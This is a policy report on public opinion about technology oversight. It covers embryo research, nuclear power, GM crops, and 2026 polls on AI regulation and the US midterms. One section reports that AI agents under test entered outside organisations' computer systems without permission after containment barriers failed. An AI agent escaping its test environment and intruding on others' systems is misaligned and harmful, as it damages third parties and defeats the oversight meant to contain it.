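American policy did not follow the change in opinion. In the 1970s the government made federal funding for IVF research depend on the approval of an ethics board. The board found such research acceptable in principle in 1979, but its charter lapsed in 1980 and the government did not replace the board. The government therefore funded no IVF research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993, though hardly anyone had chosen that outcome. Private clinics meanwhile treated patients with little federal supervision.

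In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories. It also recommended letting scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to keep one longer. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and after that an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Inspectors could also check a limit set in days, and voters could understand it. The committee wrote that the public wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", even though people disagreed about where to put them.

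At first this did not persuade Parliament. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended embryo research, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed that year.

Over those five years, a voluntary licensing body that researchers and doctors set up in 1985 showed that supervision could work, and patients and scientists campaigned together. Days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, so members of Parliament could picture the families who would benefit. The 14-day limit also let uneasy members vote for the research and vote to restrict it at the same time, though it is hard to say how much the limit contributed by itself.

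The limit also required scientists to give up little at first. Until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days, so for a quarter of a century the rule forbade something they could not do. Now that they can come close, pressure to relax it has begun. In late 2024 the authority that the 1990 Act created recommended extending the limit to 28 days.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

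In 1975 about three Americans favoured building more nuclear power plants for every one who opposed it, according to Harris polls. In the weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the two sides were almost equal. Support recovered a little that year and then declined again, and in the 1980s most Americans opposed new plants.

AI Impacts notes that by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, companies had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants and safety regulation was getting stricter. Construction costs had risen sharply, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident sped up a decline that had already begun, which may be why its effects lasted much longer than the news coverage.

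The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within three months and spread radioactive material across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed all its plants, while France kept relying on its reactors. Governments also agreed on two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them.

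An accident's effect on acceptance depends on the country, and the clearest example is Fukushima in March 2011. Japan shut down all its reactors. Germany, 9,000 kilometres away, decided within months to close its own by 2022. In the United States, Gallup found that 57 per cent of people favoured nuclear energy just before the accident and 57 per cent a year after it. German reactors had not become more dangerous than American ones in that year, but Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had grown out of it, and an earlier phase-out law that the government had only recently weakened. A proposal to close the reactors was therefore ready when the accident opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

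Opinion has since swung back. American support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls fell to 44 per cent in 2016 but reached 61 per cent in 2025, one point below its record. In 2011 a slim majority of Germans backed closing their country's reactors, but when the last three shut in April 2023, 59 per cent told the broadcaster ARD that closing them was wrong. In Japan, a poll by the Asahi newspaper in early 2023 found that a majority favoured restarting reactors, the first such result since the Fukushima accident.

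The German and Japanese changes followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made gas scarce and expensive. Gallup's analysts have linked changes in American support for nuclear power to the price of petrol, with support falling when petrol is cheap. Nuclear power cannot replace petrol in an ordinary car, so people seem to be responding more to a general worry about energy than to a comparison of ways to make electricity. Concern about climate change has also given some former opponents a reason to reconsider.

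Germany did not reopen its reactors when public opinion changed. By then, their operators had let staff go, stopped ordering fuel and begun dismantling plants. A limit on a technology can become as entrenched as a technology itself, so people who accept one when they are afraid may find it hard to undo later.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Community adopted rules on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990, before farmers anywhere grew modified crops on a large scale. At first the public seemed willing to buy food made from them. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from modified tomatoes. It was labelled as modified and cost less than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

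In March 1996 British ministers announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people who ate beef. They had spent years saying that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had fed his small daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In autumn 1996, genetically modified soya beans began to arrive from the United States, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Officials asked Europeans to trust their assurances about this unfamiliar food a few months after similar assurances about beef had proved false. By 1999 the supermarkets had also stopped selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes.

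The timing fits a loss of trust, but it also fits other explanations. AI Impacts rates mad cow disease as having little relevance to modified crops, and lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 among the events behind the same rise in opposition. The effects of two unrelated events within two years are difficult to separate. Another possible explanation is that the soya beans mainly benefited farmers and the seed company, with no benefit that shoppers could notice. The tomato purée suggests that a label and a lower price could win buyers, but not enough to withstand the opposition that followed.

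The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. In 1999, several governments said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a type of modified sweetcorn for import the following year. AI Impacts describes the moratorium as persisting today, which is more true of farming than of trade, since European farmers grow almost no modified crops but Europe imports large amounts of modified animal feed.

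Strict oversight seems to have made embryo research acceptable in Britain, but it did not do the same for genetically modified crops. Europe's 2003 rules were among the strictest in the world, and food companies responded by avoiding ingredients they would have had to label as genetically modified. Few European shoppers wanted anything from modified maize, whereas British patients had wanted what embryo research offered.

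The recent loosening concerns newer techniques, such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules covered them. The European Commission proposed exempting many of the resulting plants in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to do so in December 2025. Supporters argued that farmers needed drought-tolerant crops and that Europe was falling behind countries with lighter rules. Older modified crops stay under the old law. European governments may have found it easier to exempt a new category than to ask voters to change their minds about the old one.

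### How acceptance turns

Visible benefit can change public opinion. The birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, is the clearest example because it gave people a healthy child to weigh against the harms they had feared. Visible benefit also helps to explain the 1990 vote and why Cambridge welcomed Biogen. The benefit has to reach the people who decide. AI is unlikely to have a similar turning point, because many people already use it and have formed a view of what it does for them.

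A long period without accidents makes limits look unnecessary and makes people forget them, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. American support for nuclear power rose to 62 per cent by 2010, after three decades without a serious accident at home. But it fell by 18 points over the next six years while American reactors kept running safely, so a lack of accidents alone does not guarantee acceptance. The effect on limits is easier to see, since Cambridge repealed its rules by mistake in 1978 and nobody seems to have noticed for about two years.

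International rivalry and rising prices both weaken support for caution by making its disadvantages seem greater. The polls in Germany and Japan suggest that prices affect the public directly. Rivalry appears to affect officials more. It weakened British controls on recombinant DNA after 1978 and helped the case for gene editing in Europe, but there is no good evidence in either case that voters were asking for looser rules to keep up with another country.

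A shock to trust can turn people against a technology within a year or two, even if the shock does not involve that technology. The main evidence is the reversal over European crops, though its cause is in doubt, as already mentioned. Walters contrasts the beef scandal with recombinant DNA, where scientists warned about their own work before anything went wrong. He thinks this made the public more willing to believe them later. The case of Somerville's residents in 1981 suggests that the warning did not have this effect on everyone, and that people can remember a public warning long after experts have withdrawn it.

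The last mechanism slows the others down. An institution that a government has created to supervise a technology tends to keep working after most people have lost interest. In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who organised Asilomar wanted to abolish NIH's advisory committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the guidelines further but kept the committee. It was therefore in place to review the first authorised transfer of genes into human patients in 1990, a use the 1975 conference had not been called to settle. Britain's embryo authority has lasted more than thirty years.

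Institutions are less likely to survive when they depend on volunteers and have nothing to do. By the spring of 1979, so many members had left the Cambridge biohazards committee that it could no longer enforce the city's rules. It resumed work only because a company needed its permission to build.

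## What surveys show about support for AI oversight

The polls on test-tube babies and nuclear power suggest that opinion of a technology can change greatly within a few years. Polls about AI can differ by nearly as much within a single month, because pollsters ask different questions. In September 2026, one American poll found that 12 per cent of adults wanted AI companies to stop development, and another about a week later found that 30 per cent did. In nearly every survey, most people favour some kind of oversight, but the size of the majority depends heavily on how the question is worded.

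### Five questions about pace

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. News organisations or universities sponsored all five, so no campaign group wrote the questions.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, with YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
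| AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is "artificial intelligence (AI) technology in the U.S." now "developing too fast, not developing fast enough, or developing at about the right place"? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should American companies "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", "slow down" until the same point, keep "the current pace" or "move faster"? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
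| CBS News, with YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should American companies do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the United States "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |

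Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what anyone should do about the pace of AI. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law about it. Fox also asked about the use of AI rather than its development, so a parent who dislikes chatbots in schools could answer "too quickly" without having a view on the training of frontier systems.

Small differences in wording may matter too. The Economist's question included only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although people could also choose "about the right pace". Fox and AP-NORC included the middle answer in the question, and more people chose it. The polls took place at different times, so this may be a coincidence.

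### "Stop" and "stop until"

The two September polls that asked about action differed widely in the share who chose "stop". It was 12 per cent for CBS and 30 per cent for Quinnipiac. Chance is a poor explanation. The margin of error for a difference between two separate polls is roughly

*√(2.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.3 points*

and the gap is 18 points, about four times as large.

Quinnipiac's option included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which made it a pause with a condition for ending it. CBS's option did not say when development might start again, so it could mean the end of AI research. Someone who hopes AI will help cure her father's illness but wants it tested first could easily accept Quinnipiac's option and reject CBS's. Quinnipiac's wording also gives people a reason to say yes, since it implies that nobody has yet evaluated the systems properly.

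The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the polls differed in other ways. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and CBS about research and development in general. Quinnipiac attached the same condition to slowing down, so the wording could have drawn people to either option. Its combined figure for stopping and slowing was 77 per cent, against 55 for CBS. Different organisations recruited the respondents. The news also changed between the polls. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report, notes that President Trump announced plans for an AI force on 19 September, the day after the CBS poll ended.

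A pollster could settle this cheaply by randomly splitting one sample in two and giving each half a different version on the same days. With 800 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference between results of 12 and 30 per cent would be about 4 points.

### From disclosure to a ban

Americans support the mildest measures most. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company sponsored itself. Quinnipiac's September poll asked about independent safety standards, according to Sada El-Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report.

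Some of the figures on support for the more severe measures come from advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute, which TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes as advocating "a more cautious path", wrote its own questions for its June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published a poll on pausing AI, also campaigns for limits on the technology. Public First, a London research firm, asked about a pause in a poll for the news organisation Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results.

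| Measure | Proposal | In favour | Against, or chose something else | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% | 11% | Verasight |
| Independent testing | An outside body must review the most powerful systems before release | 89% | 11% | Verasight |
| Independent testing | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | – | Quinnipiac |
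| Testing, by an unspecified body | Companies must have systems safety-tested before release | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
| Power to block | The federal government may stop the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% | 6% strongly against | Verasight |
| Pause | An immediate halt until safety is proven (October 2025) | Just under two-thirds | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Pause | A halt to further development, rather than continuing | 48% | 31% | Politico |
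| Pause | A stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | 66% | Quinnipiac |
| Temporary ban | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Temporary ban | The same ban, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Stop with no stated end | As one of four options | 12% | 87% | CBS |

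Support falls towards the bottom of the table, partly because the questions had different formats. Verasight asked whether people supported each rule and offered four answers, none of which was "not sure". The AI Policy Institute included that option, which may be why it found 71 per cent in favour of testing when Verasight found 89 per cent in favour of review. In the institute's survey, 84 per cent of people took a side, and 85 per cent of those favoured testing.

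Support for a temporary ban depends on the alternative. A ban was the choice of 63 per cent of voters when the only other option was no regulation, but of only 21 per cent when they could choose mandatory standards instead. So about 42 per cent of voters would apparently accept a ban to avoid having no rules, but would not choose it over standards. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for banning them was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38 per cent when it was one with safeguards.

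Agree-or-disagree questions produce much higher support. In the same survey, 82 per cent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, while 21 per cent preferred a fairly similar ban to standards. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could therefore both cite this survey to support their positions.

Advocacy groups don't always get the most favourable numbers. The AI Policy Institute found less support for testing than Verasight found for outside review, and it published the full wording of its questions. Across eight versions of its questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for having standards rather than no regulation. The Future of Life Institute's figure for a pause deserves more caution because it is well above those from Politico and Quinnipiac. Also,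 a halt until safety is "proven" sounds safe, but what would count as proof is not specified.

People also agree more about whether AI needs oversight than about who should provide it. Balara reports that voters in a December 2025 Fox poll split almost evenly among the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), with 11 per cent choosing the president. The industry's share is surprising, since Verasight found six months later that only 9 per cent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 43 per cent thought the rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

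Verasight also asked whom people trusted to judge whether a model was safe, the government or its maker, Anthropic. This time people could say they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and 56 per cent did. That fits Zaller's doubts about how many people have a settled view.

### Choosing between whole proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg avoided some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between complete proposals whose features vary at random. They ran it in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 people in each country.

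Each proposal had an objective, an author and a level, and one person might have seen this pair:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Safety | Innovation |
| Author | Technology firms | Governments |
| Level | National | International |

The 14,239 participants each made nine choices between pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, which gives about 128,000 choices. Before each set of three, participants read a short account of the benefits and risks. If a participant picks a national proposal with a safety objective, nobody can tell from that choice whether she wanted safety or preferred national rules. But over thousands of pairs, proposals with a safety objective come from governments as often as from firms, and are national as often as international, so any difference in how often people choose them must come from the objective.

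The 12-point preference for safety means that people chose proposals with a safety objective about 56 per cent of the time, against 44 for innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same objective, which then couldn't affect the choice. In those pairs each proposal won half the time on average. If *s* is the percentage who chose safety when the objectives differed, then

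*0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × s = 56*

and *s* is about 60. So when people had to choose between the two objectives, safety won by roughly 60 to 40.

That is a clear preference, but much narrower than in the December 2025 Fox poll, where voters chose careful development over rapid progress by 80 to 20. This may partly be because participants in the experiment also had to consider who wrote each proposal and whether it was national or international, and careless answers would have pulled the result towards an even split. "Innovation" also probably sounds better than rushing ahead. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

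The country results show why a general question about regulation is a poor guide to what people want from it. Agreement that AI requires regulation was among the highest in China, yet the Chinese preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. If Chinese people had no preference, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 times in 100 (*p* = 0.072), and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The Chinese preference may therefore be weak or absent. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India.

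Compared with other people, those with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly and had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Lundgren and Tallberg call this group "elite", but most of its members have no influence over AI policy, and the study was not designed to test the difference. The difference may still matter, because legislators and officials tend to come from this group and may judge what the public wants partly by what their friends want. More education and higher income were also associated with more agreement that AI requires regulation, so the people most likely to endorse regulation may not be those who most want it to put safety first.

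### Slowing down and staying ahead

The strongest practical argument against slowing AI is that another country will get ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want the United States to develop AI faster than China, although its poll also found that a majority favoured slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac's results were similar. Sada El-Balad reports that 81 per cent of respondents put safety ahead of staying in the lead, while 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China.

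*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research organisation. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78 per cent rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 72 per cent did the same for American leadership in AI. Since the shares add up to 150 per cent, at least half of the respondents must have rated both at 6 or higher.

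Someone can reasonably want the United States to slow AI development and still stay ahead of China. They may think the United States is far enough ahead to slow down a little, or that China should slow down too. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above", which the researchers treat as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrust of everyone on the list. Among the arrangements listed, partnerships between countries and between governments and companies were the most popular.

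Still, people who rate two goals separately can avoid choosing between them. In the six-country Politico poll, respondents had to choose between saying that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue because of the significant benefits it would bring. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany from 13 to 15 September 2026, when the warnings from AI companies were getting heavy news coverage.

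In every country, more people chose the pause than chose continuing. According to Irtafax, support for the pause ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 per cent, and support for continuing from 30.6 to 39.8 per cent. Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that support for the pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. It also calls the result a majority for pausing, but only Britain had a majority, and a slim one. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (To Pontiki, 2026) more accurately calls it a relative majority, meaning that the pause was the most popular answer.

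The poll also asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries in AI if that meant developing it more responsibly. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent said they would. Nearly half of people who voted for Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Several other polls asked people to weigh caution against something they might want. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of 1,277 Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September 2026 thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world. YouGov asked people in seven European Union countries in late 2025 whether effective regulation or the free development of new technology mattered more. The table lists the polls with the vaguest sacrifices first.

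| Poll | What people might give up | Chose caution | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, United States | Some speed, in return for independent standards | 86% | – |
| Fox, United States | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States | The priority on staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, United States | A focus on the opportunities of AI, in return for safety review | 69% | 19% |
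| YouGov, seven EU countries | A less regulated industry that can develop freely | 55–73% | 11–20% |
| Politico, Britain and Canada | Keeping up with other countries | 53% | – |
| Politico, United States | Further significant benefits, during a pause | 48% | 31% |

Wherever both figures are available, more people favor caution than the alternative, but support for caution falls from nearly nine in ten to about half as the sacrifice becomes more definite. This roughly fits the view that early support is wide but weak, though even the lowest figure in the table is still substantial. The comparison is loose because the polls cover different countries and Politico's American question also proposes a more severe measure.

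None of these questions specifies a sum of money or a length of time. In Quinnipiac's question, slower development could mean a delay of a month or ten years. In Politico's, further benefits could mean a cancer drug or better photo editing. The deliberative polls in Texas were more concrete because they asked people whether they would pay more on their electricity bills.

A conjoint experiment could estimate how much people would pay for AI oversight by including cost as a feature of each proposal. Suppose independent testing made people 12 points more likely to choose a proposal, and each extra $5 a month on their software bills made them 4 points less likely. Testing would then be worth an average of $15 a month to them. Joan, the bookkeeper in Ohio who faced an extra $20 a month, would not be unusual if she refused. The same method could measure how long people would wait for a new medical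 tool to be tested.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, thinks the Politico results reflect a familiar kind of technology panic. He notes that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to fade as people gain experience with it. The earlier Fox poll offers limited support for that expectation. Monthly use of AI among American voters rose by 6 points in the second half of 2025, to 48 per cent, but the share who were extremely or very worried was 7 points higher than two years before. Worry had risen by 13 points among voters under 30, who use AI much more than older voters.

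The Politico poll is more encouraging for people who think credible warnings can be enough. In all six countries, more people thought that AI company employees who say AI could kill everyone are sincere than thought they are marketing their products. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. The largest group among them, 26 per cent of all respondents, rated the risk as moderate.

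### Party differences

American Democrats are more worried about the pace of AI than Republicans are. Four of the polls that Hendrix compared give results by party.

| Poll and answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, January: too quickly | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| CBS, September: stop or slow down | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September: too fast | 76% | – | 54% | 22 |
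| The Economist, October: too quickly | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 |

Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but in the CBS poll most of them did not want companies to slow down or stop. Republican leaders had given their voters a reason to oppose a slowdown despite this concern. In September, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax and argued that slowing down would help China. In the Politico poll, 44 per cent of Trump voters supported a pause and 40 per cent supported continuing. Among Kamala Harris voters, 58 per cent supported a pause and 28 per cent supported continuing.

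Specific safeguards divided the parties much less. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 72 per cent of each party supported mandatory safety testing. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of measures that mention a foreign threat, such as export controls (72 to 61 per cent). Safeguards may be less partisan than the pace of AI development, since a Republican can want an off switch and still want to beat China. But the institute did its survey before Trump attacked the warnings, so timing may explain some of the difference.

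Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach.

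In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. The parties might therefore split over these issues. A politician who defends a testing rule as a way to keep humans in control could appeal to both parties, while one who defends it as a way to limit data centres' water use would mostly appeal to Democrats.

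### Opinion outside the West

People in much of Asia are far less anxious about AI than Americans are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, summarised in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), only 16 per cent of South Koreans and 19 per cent of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans. Only Italy matched the American share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate it.

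People who are optimistic about AI can still support regulating it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, most people in India and South Africa agreed that AI requires regulation, though less strongly than people in the other countries. They showed no clear preference between government rules and company rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules, perhaps because they doubt their government can handle the subject. People in every country except China and the United States, which lead in AI, preferred international rules to national ones.

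Trust in governments to regulate AI varies even more than concern about it does. The Pew Research Center found that 89 per cent of Indians and 74 per cent of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks. People who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it, as are supporters of the governing parties in many places. Only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so their trust probably reflects their opinion of their government more than their views on AI policy. That trust would help the Indian government introduce lax rules as much as strict ones.

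## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change opinion and votes?

In 2026, Americans learned of several new reasons to worry about AI within a few months and then voted in national elections. That makes the year a useful test of the view that oversight follows visible harm. If the view is right, costs that ordinary people could see at home should have changed opinion and votes much more than accidents they never noticed.

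### The incidents

In July 2026, AI companies began disclosing that AI agents under test had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, such as looking for weaknesses in a network. The barriers meant to keep the agents inside the tests had failed or were missing. More disclosures followed in September.

The companies described intrusions into computers, not deaths or injuries. Specialists could trace the damage to AI, but few people outside the affected organisations would have noticed anything wrong. For most of the public, the incidents were therefore closer to a near miss than to the elixir deaths of 1937. They could still have acted as a focusing event, since Slovic's work suggests that even a near miss can alarm people if the technology is unfamiliar.

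### Changes in opinion

The best evidence of a change comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked Americans the same questions before and after the disclosures began.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% | – | – | 66% |
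| Put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |

Support for more regulation rose by six points in ten months. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, the margin of error for that change is about 4 points, so the rise is probably real but not large. But it could have happened in the spring, before anyone had heard of the incidents.

The share who made AI a priority tripled, rising by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two months. The first disclosures came in July, so the August figure should already have included some of any immediate reaction. Most of the rise came after August, when more incidents were becoming public, company leaders were warning about their own products and the election campaign was under way. The incidents may have contributed, but their timing alone does not explain the rise very well.

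This partly contradicts the prediction that AI would stay a low priority. In October AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44) and healthcare (41). Polls from 2027 will show whether concern fades again, as Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests.

Comparing polls by different pollsters can make the change look larger. The share of voters who thought AI was moving too quickly was 12 points higher in The Economist's October poll than in the January poll by Fox News (2026), but the questions were worded differently, which may explain the gap.

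The gap between the parties was 10 points in the Fox poll and 23 points in The Economist's October poll. The Democratic figure was 18 points higher in October, while the Republican figure was only 5 points higher. Wording is a weaker explanation here, because a question that makes "too quickly" easier to choose should raise both parties' figures by similar amounts. The parties may therefore have moved apart during the year, as Zaller's model would predict, but confirming this would take repeated polls by one organisation.

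In Navigator's October poll, 74 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of independents supported more regulation. This does not look like a settled party dispute, because independents would normally fall between the two parties if people were simply following party leaders.

### Other reasons to worry

Voters were already reacting against data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, well before July. *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, described electricity costs as a key issue in the November 2025 elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities. The state's main power company had raised bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month.

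Local votes on data centres followed in the spring of 2026. In April, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require voter approval for large local tax subsidies of a kind used for data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether. Residents expected noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates, Governing reports. By late August, public opinion of data centres had swung from cautiously optimistic to largely negative, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

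People can see that their electricity bill has risen more easily than they can tell why. Analysts told the Associated Press that bills were also rising because utilities were modernising the grid and protecting it against storms and wildfires. Some voters therefore probably blamed data centres for increases that also had other causes.

Many people also feared for their jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard from young union members who worried about the careers they were just beginning. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes his impression that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Navigator found that 49 per cent of people who were uneasy about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29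 per cent of those who were confident. Rising prices may partly explain why worry about AI grew.

Many of the most prominent warnings from company leaders came in September, so they fit the timing of Navigator's figures better than data centres or job fears do. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks such warnings reinforced anxieties people already had. But the warnings and the later disclosures came at almost the same time, so a monthly poll can't separate their effects.

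The president's opposition to a slowdown probably had more effect on the party gap than on overall concern. By August, he had also become the data-centre industry's most prominent defender (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

Navigator also asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI. Safety and security came first at 44 per cent, followed by the economy and effects on society at 35 per cent each. The incidents fall under safety and security, so its lead is some evidence that they mattered. But the category ranges from scams to threats to humanity, and the poll doesn't show which of these worried people.

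### How many voters cared

Polls from the November elections seem to conflict on whether AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar reported on by Mills that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent".

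Most of the disagreement comes from the form of the questions. Voters in the exit poll could call several issues crucial, while Cygnal's figure covers only the main reason for their vote. Corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for about nine in ten voters in the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published. Joan, the bookkeeper in Ohio, might honestly call data centres crucial because of her electricity bill and also tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove her vote. The polls also asked about different subjects, data centres in NBC's case and AI in Cygnal's, and some people who oppose data centres may have no strong view of AI.

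If the 23 per cent of voters who called data centres crucial each had four crucial issues, and each issue was equally likely to be the main one, about 6 per cent of all voters would name data centres as their main reason. Cygnal found 1 per cent, which suggests that AI was usually a secondary reason even for people who cared about it, though the two polls are too different for an exact calculation.

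Pre-election polls show the same effect. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) let people rate any number of issues as very important. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports an AP-NORC poll that asked what Congress should treat as a high priority. The table is ordered roughly from questions that forced people to choose between issues to questions that did not.

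| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% |
| Navigator, October | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | 21% |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much did data centres matter to your vote? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
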